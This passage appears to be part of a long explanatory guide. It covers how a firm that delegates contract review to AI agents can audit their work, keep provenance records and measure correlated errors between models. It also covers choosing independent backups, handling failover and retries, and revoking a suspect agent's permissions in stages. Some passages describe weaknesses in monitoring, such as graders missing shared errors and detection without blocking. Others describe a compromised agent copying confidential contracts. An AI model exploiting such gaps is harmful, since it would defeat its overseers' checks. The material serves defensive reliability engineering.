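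Using another AI agent as the auditor would cost less, but it may miss the errors that C makes. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models gave the same answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. Lawyers should also pick the contracts they review at random, because a plausible error such as a £2 million cap would not draw their attention to that contract.

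An answer passed along a chain is best checked before another agent builds on it. Singh and Pawar compared figures with reference data from company filings after every step, which left 16.2% of the false figures in the final reports. A single check at the end left 58.4%, hardly better than the 60.7% with no check. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of early checking, because the end check could only flag errors, with no agent left to correct them. Still, the check after the first agent caught 75.4% on its own. Average quality scores were lower with the early checks (3.93 out of 5) than with the end check (4.44), mainly because agents often removed a false figure without replacing it with the right one.

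After finding a fault, delegators still have to repair the work that already depends on it. To recall that work, they need a record of which results came from C, which version of C produced them and which later decisions used them. Agents have to record this as they work, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. For example, Metales and colleagues tested a program that detects copied news articles by comparing their text. It found 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the 600 that language models had reworded.

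Xie and colleagues built a system that keeps such a record. It splits each message into single claims, notes where each claim came from, and checks it against claims already confirmed. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the system blocks the message and returns it for correction. The table compares this system with agents that only reviewed their own messages, on tasks into which the researchers had inserted a false claim. A token is a short piece of text, and providers usually charge by the token.

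| Method | Final results free of the false claim | Tokens per usable result | Time per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Record of claims, fastest setting | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Record of claims, strictest setting | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

When the system could detect false claims but not block or return them, only 3.1% of results were free of the error, although the system still used almost 35,000 tokens per task. Monitoring may therefore do little for delegators who have no way to stop or reverse bad work.

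Records also make a recall smaller. Suppose the lawyers discover C's fault after 40 days, when C has completed 40,000 reviews, 2,000 of them on contracts with a liability cap. The lawyers can handle 50 emergency reviews a day. If the record shows only that C did the work, they need 800 days to recheck everything. If it also shows which contracts contain such a cap, they need 40 days. This requires storing details of confidential contracts, and every agent along the chain has to pass the record on.

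The lawyers should start with contracts that nobody has signed yet, where a correction can still prevent the loss. Once a contract is signed, the building firm may learn from a recall only that its supplier owes it much less than the firm thought. The firm also has to notify the bank, whose agent approved the loan without seeing C's review.

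## Choose backups that rarely fail at the same time

The building firm still needs someone to read new contracts during an outage or while lawyers work through a recall. It will use a backup only when its usual agent has failed, so a good backup is one that still works at those times. The agent with the second-best record may not, because that record covers ordinary days.

### How often both agents fail

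The conditional failure rate is the chance that the backup fails when the main agent has failed. Multiplying it by the main agent's failure rate gives the joint failure rate, which is how often the firm has no working agent. Suppose the main contract agent fails on 1% of days and the firm can choose between two backups.

| Backup | Failure rate on all days | Failure rate when the main agent has failed | Joint failure rate |
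|---|---|---|---|
| 99% reliable, shares many causes of failure with the main agent | 1% | 50% | 0.5%, or one day in 200 |
| 95% reliable, independent of the main agent | 5% | 5% | 0.05%, or one day in 2,000 |

The independent backup has a worse record than the 99% reliable one, but it leaves the firm without a review only a tenth as often. Even an independent backup that failed every other day would do no worse than the 99% reliable one. If a day without reviews costs the firm £50,000, choosing the independent backup saves an average of about £82,000 a year, so the firm could reasonably pay up to that much more per year for it.

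Marketplace records can't guide the choice of backup, because they cover each agent separately. If two agents each fail on 1% of days, the share of days on which both fail could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

When nobody has measured the joint rate, engineers often estimate it with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe it as perhaps the most common method across industries. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into βλ, the rate of failures with a common cause, and (1 − β)λ, the rate of failures that affect the component alone.

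Suppose two agents each fail 1% of the time and β, the share of each agent's failures that come from a common cause, is 10%. A common cause then stops both agents 0.1% of the time. Each also fails separately 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide about 0.008% of the time (0.9% × 0.9%). The joint failure rate is therefore about 0.11%, or about 11 times the 0.01% rate for independent agents.

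| Number of agents | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

A third agent barely helps in the last column, because the model assumes that a common cause stops every agent at once. Halving β to 5% would help much more, cutting the joint rate for two agents to about 0.06%. That assumption is too pessimistic if the third agent doesn't share the cause, so a firm with a varied set of backups should estimate β for each pair.

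Engineers usually choose β with a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and gives values from 0.5% to 5% for control units and from 1% to 10% for sensors and the devices they trigger. Rausand and Lundteigen note that its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. An older checklist by Humphreys goes up to 30% for the worst designs and gives the most weight to operating procedures and physical separation. Both checklists are for industrial equipment, and software can be much worse. In the experiments below, some pairs of programs shared all their failures.

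### Voting among agents

To catch wrong answers as well as cover outages, the firm could give every contract to several agents and accept the majority's answer. It would pay for several reviews of each contract, and the benefit would depend on how correlated the agents' errors were.

If n estimates all have the same correlation r with one another, averaging them reduces random error as much as averaging n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, estimates from five agents are equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent estimates, and estimates from a hundred agents are equivalent to just under two. Adding more agents never raises this number above 1/r, which is 2 in this example.

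This formula assumes that the estimates are numerical, equally accurate and free of any shared bias. If all five agents overstate a supplier's liability by £100,000, their average does too. The formula is only a rough guide when agents vote on answers that are either right or wrong, because the result also depends on how the errors cluster.

Suppose each of five agents misreads 10% of contracts. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.9% of contracts. If half of each agent's errors occur on contracts that all five misread, the majority is wrong on about 5.1%, and adding more agents can't bring this below 5%. Voting can even raise the error rate on difficult contracts. If each agent has a 60% chance of misreading a contract, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

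Two agents are enough if the firm has something safe to do when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. The building firm could send a contract to a lawyer when its two agents disagree about it. In the example with shared errors, two agents would disagree on about 9.5% of contracts and let the 5% that both misread go through, which is about as many errors as a vote among five agents would leave.

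### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers who rely on such comparisons usually assume that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this by having 27 students at two American universities write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

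Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests. If they had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such tests. The shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result once a computer rounds the numbers.

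The researchers' counts also show that a program's failure record can be a misleading guide to choosing a backup. Program 8, written in Virginia, failed 323 tests. The table shows how three programs written in California would have done as its backup.

| Backup for program 8 | Failures in a million tests | Failures on the 323 tests that program 8 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program 20 | 936 | 323 (100%) |
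| Program 22 | 9,656 | 36 (11%) |
| Program 24 | 260 | 0 |

Program 20 was right 99.9% of the time, but it would have been no help as a backup for program 8 because it failed every time program 8 did. Program 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs, but it was right in 89% of the cases where program 8 failed. Knight and Leveson concluded that using several versions may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that the versions fail independently, though they did not reject the approach. They also warned that their result might not extend beyond the one small problem they studied.

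*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. It used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 initial tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

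Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. They regard this as strong evidence for using several versions, but most of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program that failed 10,469 tests. Without that program, the average for a single program is 173.

Voting didn't remove the most common fault. The specification required the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. The failure counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs had this fault and failed the same 419 tests. Any voting group with two of those programs also failed all 419. The fault appeared in programs from several tools and in all three languages.

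A few other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle. Unclear instructions can make agents from different providers fail together. If the building firm's instructions don't specify whether a liability cap includes legal costs, both of its agents may make the same wrong guess. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which engineers wrote two separate specifications and compared them before anyone wrote a program. The firm could similarly have two employees write the instructions independently and then compare them.

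Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was only 24%.

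Choosing the right models helped more. Groups of five programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, achieved 69% of the possible improvement. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. But no combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of problems alone. The most reliable pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, solved 97%. A firm that only wants fewer wrong answers should therefore look for the best single agent before paying for several to vote, though it still needs a second agent for when the first is unavailable.

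Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. Programs that failed different tests often contained the same underlying mistake, so two agents can look more independent in a test than they are. The researchers used fairly small or older models and left out very easy and very hard problems, so the percentages may differ for today's best agents.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

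Errors also overlap outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 60% figure mentioned earlier, compares the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public comparison of models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten possible answers per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

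These percentages matter for voting because agents that make the same mistake can form a majority, whereas different mistakes leave a visible disagreement. The percentages don't show how often both models are wrong.

Kim and colleagues examined what predicts the overlap. On HELM, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more than two models of average accuracy. On the second set, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture added 8, while the same difference in accuracy added about 5.

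Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite, that more accurate models shared fewer failures with other models. However, they counted failures on the same test even when the programs failed in different ways, while Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers. A buyer therefore can't tell from two agents' accuracy alone how much their errors will overlap.

Shared errors also distort tests of a backup when another model grades them. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. The building firm should therefore not let its main agent's model grade the backup.

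In forecasting, the overlap looks even larger. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. At that correlation, averaging the three models' forecasts reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasts. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

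This comparison probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If an event with a 30% chance happens, every forecaster who sensibly said 30% has an error of −0.7. Unpredictable events therefore make errors correlate even among forecasters who share no faults. The human figures also come from other research. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared fault. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not correct this.

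### What to measure before choosing

Unrelated models also fail together when questions are difficult, just as students who have never met fail the same hard exam questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed both sets of multiple-choice answers with a method from exam statistics that accounts for each question's difficulty as well as each model's ability. On HELM, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. On the second set, some remained, apparently because models from the same developers or families behaved alike. Garg had also worked on the original study.

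The result also depends on which models a researcher includes. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost uncorrelated, because the method treated any question they all failed as hard. The correlation appeared when they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to justify their choice of baseline and check whether other baselines give the same result.

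A buyer can avoid most of this dispute by looking at how often both agents are wrong on the same contract. Suppose half of the firm's contracts are easy, and two agents each misread 1% of them. The other half are hard, and each agent misreads 19% of those. Each agent is then wrong on 10% of all contracts. If their errors are independent within each half, both are wrong on 1.8% of all contracts, while a calculation that ignores difficulty would predict 1%. By Jo and colleagues' method, these agents have no excess correlation, but the firm still gets two wrong reviews on those contracts.

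The firm's best remedy depends on the reason for the overlap. If some contracts are hard for every model, another provider's model will help less than a lawyer would. If the errors come from one developer's training, changing providers may be enough.

The firm should therefore run both agents on a random sample of its own contracts, with correct answers from lawyers, and divide the number that both got wrong by the number the main agent got wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a related ratio for AI systems that check software, which divides a checker's miss rate on another system's mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source. A ratio of 1 means independence. For a backup, the equivalent is its failure rate on tasks that the main agent failed, divided by its failure rate on all tasks. This is 1.8 in the example with easy and hard contracts, and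 50 for the 99% reliable backup at the start of this section.

If the main agent fails on only 1% of contracts, a random sample needs about 3,000 of them to include 30 failures. The firm can save work by collecting 30 contracts that the main agent is known to have misread and testing the backup on those. If the backup gets all 30 right, the firm can be 95% confident that the backup fails on less than about 10% of the contracts the main agent misreads.

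Those 30 contracts should come from random audits or planted tasks. If the firm found them by comparing the main agent's answers with the backup's, the test will make the backup look independent, because a comparison reveals only the errors the two don't share.

Outages need to be measured separately, using logs of when each agent answered, because two agents can make different mistakes and still stop at the same time. Testing also can't rule out a rare common cause. If two agents each fail once in 10,000 tasks and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same task once in 100 million. Confirming that rate would take about 300 million tasks without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli make this argument about software that must almost never fail in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. For rare events such as a government order,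 the firm has to rely on its map of dependencies.

### Training models to make different mistakes

Developers can also try to train models whose errors are independent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how to use a single dataset to train several models that are rarely all wrong about the same case.

One method is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. If each model has a 5% chance of getting a particular case wrong, three models trained on separate data will all get it wrong with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But the three models need three times as much data in total for each to be as accurate as a single model.

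Developers can also train every model on all the data but with different random choices, such as the order of the examples. This works if errors come mainly from those choices and not from the data. Cohen and colleagues express this condition through ρ, the highest chance that two models disagree about a given case when they are trained with the same random choices on different samples from the same source. If a single model is wrong about a case with probability q, below one half, the chance that all k models are wrong about it is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. This bound holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of possible samples.

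With q at 5%, ρ at 0.01% and three models, the bound is 0.11³, or about 0.13%, for at least 99% of samples. That is about ten times the rate with separate data. The amount of data needed grows roughly with 1/ρ², so making ρ this small requires an enormous amount. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider splitting the data more practical, unless a developer needs the stability for another reason.

Training repeatedly on the same data can't supply information that the data lack. If one contract in 1,000 contains an unusual liability clause, a training set of 1,000 contracts has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, and a set of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. Every model trained on a set without an example may misread the clause.

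The proofs cover models that answer yes or no, such as one that decides whether a contract contains a liability cap, but not agents that write whole reviews. Many agents share a pretrained base, and Cohen and colleagues leave many such settings to future research. A firm that trains its own small models to flag risky clauses could use data splitting, but a buyer of finished agents can only ask whether the operators trained or adapted them on separate data.

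### Compare the types of backup

Backups differ in which common causes they remove, and the more they remove, the more they tend to cost.

| Backup | Common causes it removes | Common causes that remain | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second instance of the same agent | Failure of one machine or, if it runs elsewhere, one site | Model errors, bad updates, provider outages, legal withdrawal | Little beyond extra computing |
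| Another model from the same provider | Retirement or a faulty update of one model, and some errors | The provider's shared systems and finances, and orders against the company | Testing the instructions on a second model |
| Another provider's model | Outages and decisions at one company, and more of the errors | Similar training data, hard tasks, and perhaps a data centre or government | A second contract and security review, and repeated testing |
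| An open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Provider outages, retirement and unannounced changes | Similar training data, hard tasks, the firm's own power and network | Hardware that is often idle, and staff to maintain it |
| A simple rule-based program | Dependence on any model, and errors that models learn in training | Mistakes in the instructions, and faults in the firm's own computers | Writing and updating rules, which cover only narrow tasks |
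| Trained people | Almost all technical causes | Unclear instructions, and some human misconceptions | Salaries, regular practice and slower work |

A second instance of the same model suits a firm that mainly worries about machine failure. The weak results of voting among a single model's answers suggest that a second instance does little to prevent wrong answers. Another model from the same provider may share more with the first than you would expect from its name, as Mythos 5 did with Fable 5.

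Another provider's model is often the best backup for ordinary outages, provided the dependency map shows no shared data centre. It prevents fewer shared errors than a buyer might expect because, as Ghanem points out, different companies train models on much of the same public material.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it. If the building firm runs a copy on its own computers, the provider can't retire or alter that copy, and an order to the provider doesn't switch it off, though a government could still forbid its use. The firm has to find and install updates itself. A local copy makes most sense for work that can't wait through a long withdrawal, such as the 19 days without Fable 5.

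A rule-based program can be a more independent backup than another AI model, but only for the faults its rules cover. A program could search each contract for a liability cap, extract the amount and flag any cap lower than the contract price. It would have caught the review that turned a £200,000 cap into £2 million, if its rules covered the clause's wording. It couldn't judge whether an unusual indemnity was fair. Because the program is cheap to run, the firm can check every contract with it, even when the main agent is working.

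Lawyers can handle cases that rules don't cover, and they keep working when every model is unavailable, but they are not fully independent of the models. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters' biases across five topics had a 0.87 correlation with the models' biases. Five topics are too few to rule out chance, but a resemblance is plausible because models learn from what people write. Ghanem adds that people who see an AI's verdict before forming their own view are no longer independent of it. A lawyer acting as a check should therefore read the contract before seeing the agent's review.

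The building firm can use different backups for different contracts. It could use another provider's agent for routine supply contracts during an outage, run the liability program on every contract, and keep its lawyers for contracts where an error could cost more than the review. For the hospital contract, where it may not trust any agent, a lawyer would do the main review and the agent could do the second check.

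## Switch to a backup without overloading it, and test the switch

A good backup doesn't help the building firm if the switch to it fails. When a popular contract agent stops working, a thousand delegators may send their contracts to the same replacement within seconds and overload it. Failover, the move from a failed agent to a backup, has five steps.

| Step | What to decide | How a mistake shows |
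|---|---|---|
| Detect the failure | How long to wait for an answer, and how many misses count as a failure | Too quick: work moves while the agent is merely slow. Too slow: contracts pile up before anything moves |
| Stop sending work | Whether to cut the agent off completely or keep sending a few test requests | No cut-off: requests keep timing out. No test requests: nobody notices the recovery |
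| Decide which tasks wait | Each task's deadline, and whether anyone can undo it | Routine reviews fill the backup while urgent ones miss their deadlines, or a supplier gets paid twice |
| Move the rest | How fast, and with how much of the earlier work attached | The backup refuses requests, or asks for facts the firm has already supplied |
| Return | When to go back, and how much work to send at first | The agent fails again, or tasks bounce between the two agents |

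### Detect the failure and stop sending work

Most outages first appear as a missing answer, so a delegator has to decide how long to wait. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends choosing an acceptable share of healthy requests to abandon by mistake, such as 0.1%, and setting the limit so that the other 99.9% finish in time. If 99.9% of contract reviews take less than six minutes, delegators who send 1,000 contracts a day and wait six minutes for each would wrongly give up on about one a day. With a much shorter limit, a slight slowdown could make every delegator resend its contracts, and the extra work could turn the slowdown into an outage.

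Waiting too long also does harm, because each unanswered request takes up space in the software that sent it. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service that can hold 1,000 requests at a time, receives 1,000 a second and normally answers each in a tenth of a second. If 5% of requests never finish and each keeps its place for 100 seconds, those requests alone would need 5,000 places, so the service fails about 80% of all requests instead of 5%.

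An answer doesn't prove that an agent works, either. When AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in October 2025, its support site switched to another region as planned, but an account system then sent invalid responses that locked out legitimate customers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*, engineers had designed the site to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if it responded wrongly. The short test clauses that a delegator sends its agents can catch such failures if the delegator counts a wrong answer as a failure.

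Once a delegator detects a failure, it can use a circuit breaker, software that stops all requests to a service when errors pass a set level. The breaker later lets through an occasional test request and reconnects if one succeeds. *FailureAtlas* recommends a shared breaker for everyone who reaches a provider through the same gateway, the software that routes requests to different models. Amazon prefers to limit retries, because breakers are hard to test and can make recovery much slower.

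A delegator with a tested backup has a better reason to use a breaker than a service with nowhere else to send its work. But if a thousand delegators copy the same settings, their breakers will cut off the main agent and reconnect to it in unison, so each delegator should use slightly different settings from the others.

### Keep irreversible tasks out of the automatic switch

Tomašev and colleagues propose basing the response to a failure on whether the task is reversible. Software can reassign a reversible task automatically, but a failure in a critical, irreversible task should stop the work or bring in a person. A contract review is reversible until somebody acts on it, usually irreversibly, by signing the contract or paying the supplier.

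An action may have gone through even if no confirmation arrives. Suppose the firm's purchasing agent pays £1.5 million for steel, and the connection drops before the bank's confirmation arrives. If a backup takes over and pays again, the supplier gets £3 million. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a reference that lets the bank recognise a repeated request and return the first result instead of paying again.

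*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that calculates the key from chosen details of the request and, by default, stores it for 24 hours. If those details include free text, a backup that words the request differently will produce a different key, and the system will treat a repeated payment as new. The same will happen if the outage lasts more than a day, because the key will have expired. After a long outage, a person should therefore check the bank's records before any payment is sent again.

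Saved work can cause the same problem. If an agent saves its progress, makes a payment and then crashes, restarting from the saved point may repeat the payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payments, unauthorised email forwarding and a way past a malware check. One remedy is a separate log of irreversible actions that the restarted agent checks before acting, but this works only if someone has marked the action as irreversible.

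### Move work without flooding the backup

The backup also needs the history of each task. Pandey and Singh (2026) tested this in *ContinuityBench* with conversations that began with a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, and ended with a question about it. They made the main model fail at that question. Across 750 switches, a backup that received the whole conversation gave the right fact 744 times, while one that received only the last message never did. The second backup had no way of knowing the answer, but such a backup still returns a normal-looking reply, so software that checks only for a response would record a successful switch.

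Retries can overload the backup before much of the useful work has reached it. Suppose the firm's purchasing program, the marketplace's gateway and the contract agent's own software each try three times before giving up. Each try by the purchasing program can lead to three by the gateway, and each of those can lead to three calls from the agent to its model, so one contract can produce up to 27 calls. If each call fails independently with probability p, the average number of calls per contract is (1 − p²⁷)/(1 − p).

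| Chance that a call fails | Average calls if all three layers retry | Average calls if only one layer retries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 27 | 3 |

When failures are rare, retries add little load and recover from most of them. Even at a 90% failure rate, a contract would get through 94% of the time with all three layers retrying, versus 27% with only one. This makes heavy retrying attractive to each delegator. But when the failures come from overload, everyone's extra calls raise the failure rate, which is why Amazon calls retries "selfish" and recommends retrying at only one layer.

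Even then, each contract can produce three calls, far more than 30% headroom can absorb. A retry limit can fix this by capping the total. For example, Google suggests allowing a program 60 retries a minute, after which it reports failure instead of retrying. If a delegator limits retries to 10% of its normal requests, its load on the backup can't exceed 1.1 times normal.

The timing of retries matters too. With exponential backoff, a program doubles its wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, then four. Delegators that failed together would still retry together, so each adds a random delay, called jitter. Pandey and Singh used neither when they switched 100 conversations at once to a backup that accepted 15 requests a minute. They retried every refused conversation after exactly two seconds, which produced up to 3,000 requests a minute, and the backup stayed locked.

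Pandey and Singh, who work for a company that makes gateways, conclude that backoff with jitter is enough to solve the problem. Their final test doesn't show this, because it used a different backup. Jitter spreads requests over time but doesn't add capacity, so at 15 requests a minute, 100 conversations would have taken almost seven minutes to get through even if the requests had been perfectly spaced.

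If demand still exceeds capacity, the backup's operator can shed load by refusing some requests immediately. It has to act early, because an overloaded service may not recover until traffic falls far below its normal level. In Google's example, a service that runs well at 10,000 requests a second starts to crash at 11,000. Once only a tenth of its servers are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before it can recover. The operator should first refuse work that has already missed its deadline, then work that can wait.

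The headroom formula gives the spare capacity the whole market needs, but a delegator can also pay to reserve backup capacity for its critical tasks. Operators often sell more reservations than they can honour at once, expecting few customers to use them on the same day. That is unsafe if the customers all depend on the same main agent. The contract should state whether the reserved capacity will still be available if every other customer claims theirs at the same time.

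Moving traffic can cause an outage even when no agent has failed. OpenAI reported that on 14 July 2026 a change to its routing settings sent much more of ChatGPT's web traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. That part became overloaded, and for about 40 minutes some people couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in. OpenAI's existing safeguards didn't prevent the change, but service recovered about a minute after engineers reversed it. OpenAI plans to limit how much traffic a staged change can move at once and to show engineers the likely effect beforehand. A delegator could similarly limit how much traffic its own failover moves at once.

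### Clear the backlog before returning to normal

OpenAI recovered quickly, probably because people who couldn't open ChatGPT left little unfinished work for its computers to process. Agents' tasks often wait in a queue, so agents may recover more like AWS did after its outage. That outage began when two automated programs tried to update the internet address of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services rely on. One program replaced the new settings with old ones, and the other then deleted the old ones, leaving no address.

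| Pacific time, 19–20 October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | The database's address disappears |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the address, and customers reconnect over the next 15 minutes |
| 2:25 to 5:28 am | The system that manages physical servers struggles to register them again |
| 6:21 to 10:36 am | A backlog of network settings leaves new virtual servers without connections |
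| 9:36 am | Engineers turn off an automatic failover that has been removing healthy capacity |
| 11:23 am to 1:50 pm | Engineers gradually lift their limits on requests for new virtual servers |
| 2:20 pm | AWS declares the event over |

The original fault lasted two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption continued for almost 12 hours after engineers fixed that fault. AWS explains that its physical servers must renew their registration regularly, and many registrations had expired while the database was unreachable. When the system tried to renew them all, each renewal took so long that it timed out and went back into the queue. This resembles a retry storm, but within one company. Engineers had no established procedure for it, and at 4:14 am they began limiting new work and restarting selected machines to empty the queues.

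A backlog of network settings caused the next delay. New virtual servers started before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks even when they were working. The checks then alternated between passing and failing, which overloaded the checking system and triggered automatic failover. Some customers' applications lost healthy capacity and didn't have enough left to handle their load. Virtual servers that were running before the outage stayed healthy, so the long recovery mainly hurt customers who needed new ones or whose traffic went through the affected equipment.

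AWS plans to limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove and to slow incoming work as queues grow. Delegators returning to a repaired agent can similarly send it a small share of new contracts first and release the waiting ones at a fixed rate. They should also keep the backup running until the queue is empty.

### Agree on the backup and limit repeated switching

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, the DeepMind paper by Tomašev and colleagues, proposes settling much of this in the contract between delegator and agent. One clause would name a backup and transfer the task and payment to it if the main agent missed a checkpoint. The agent would also have to submit a cryptographic proof that it had done the agreed computation, without revealing confidential data. If a thousand contracts with a shared agent name the same backup, the backup clause could make a failure worse by overloading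 that backup. A marketplace operator could spread the named backups across several providers and reject clauses that would exceed the capacity those providers have reserved.

The paper also suggests a standard format for checkpoints, so that a second agent could continue a half-finished task. The contract would then need a way to measure how much the first agent had completed and pay for it. Checkpoints should be kept on storage that the failed provider doesn't control. If the first agent gave wrong answers, the backup needs a checkpoint from before the fault, or it will continue from the error.

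Tomašev and colleagues propose cooldown periods before agents can bid for a task again, and higher fees for frequent switching, to stop tasks from passing back and forth between barely qualified agents. They would also damp changes in reputation. They give no formula, but a marketplace could calculate each day's score as 90% of the previous score plus 10% of that day's success rate. An agent with a score of 0.99 would then fall to 0.89, rather than zero, after a day on which every task failed.

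Damping prevents one bad morning from driving away customers for months, but it also slows the fall in an agent's score when the agent becomes unreliable. The agent in this example would need seven days of complete failure for its score to fall below 0.5. Delegators should therefore use the damped score to choose an agent for future work, and current test results to decide whether to stop sending work today.

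### Revoke permissions in stages unless someone has confirmed a compromise

The DeepMind paper also proposes an "algorithmic circuit breaker" for permissions. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system would immediately cancel its access across the whole delegation chain. This is a sensible precaution for an agent with one delegator, but if a thousand delegators use the agent, the circuit breaker would stop all the work they had given it at the same time, including tasks that the agent had passed to others.

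A sudden drop in reputation is also weak evidence of bad intent. An ordinary outage causes a burst of failures that could trip the breaker, so a half-hour fault might leave delegators restoring permissions for the rest of the day. The paper lists false complaints as a way to sabotage a competitor, so a rival could use them to trigger a shutdown. The proposal also conflicts with damping, because a heavily damped score can't drop suddenly. A breaker should use independent test results or direct signs of intrusion instead of the public score.

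The marketplace could revoke permissions in stages. It would immediately stop the agent from paying, signing, deleting files, sending messages or granting access to others. It would then restrict the agent to reading the contract under review, and hold each result until someone checks it. Finally, it would move delegators to backups in groups, starting with the most urgent work. If it moved 100 of 1,000 delegators every 15 minutes, the last group would move two hours and 15 minutes after the first.

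An attacker who controls the agent could use those two hours to copy confidential contracts, which takes seconds and can't be undone. The paper's separate proposal for narrow access tokens would limit the loss, for instance by letting the agent read only one project's folder. But where access is broad, staging the switch may protect the market from an outage while allowing a much worse leak.

The choice between immediate and staged revocation depends on how likely a compromise is. Suppose revoking access immediately would cost delegators £2 million more than doing it in stages, and leaving a compromised agent connected during the stages would cost £20 million. Immediate revocation is then cheaper on average if the chance of a compromise exceeds 10%. A key theft confirmed by the operator would easily justify it, while a burst of timeouts with no other warning signs probably wouldn't.

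### Test the switch before an outage

Engineers often don't discover that a recovery procedure is broken until they need it. Tauschek notes in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that AWS took more than four hours to recover from a storage outage in 2017 because nobody had fully restarted some of its largest systems for years. To find such problems earlier, the building firm can send its backup a small share of ordinary contracts every day. It can also block its main agent at a planned time, with staff ready to step in.

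A planned shutdown by one firm tests whether its own software can switch, but the backup may have spare capacity because no other firm is switching. The firm can make the drill more realistic by asking the backup's operator to limit the firm to its reserved capacity. Only a marketplace operator or regulator could organise a drill in which many delegators switch together. Outside such joint drills, delegators should schedule their tests on different days to avoid overloading a shared backup.

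Engineers can also inject faults, deliberately causing small failures and watching the response. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a working system. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and creates permanent, temporary or intermittent faults. The firm's software should retry after a temporary fault and switch after a permanent one. An intermittent fault tests whether the cooldown period stops the software from switching back and forth. The firm should inject wrong answers as well as missing ones.

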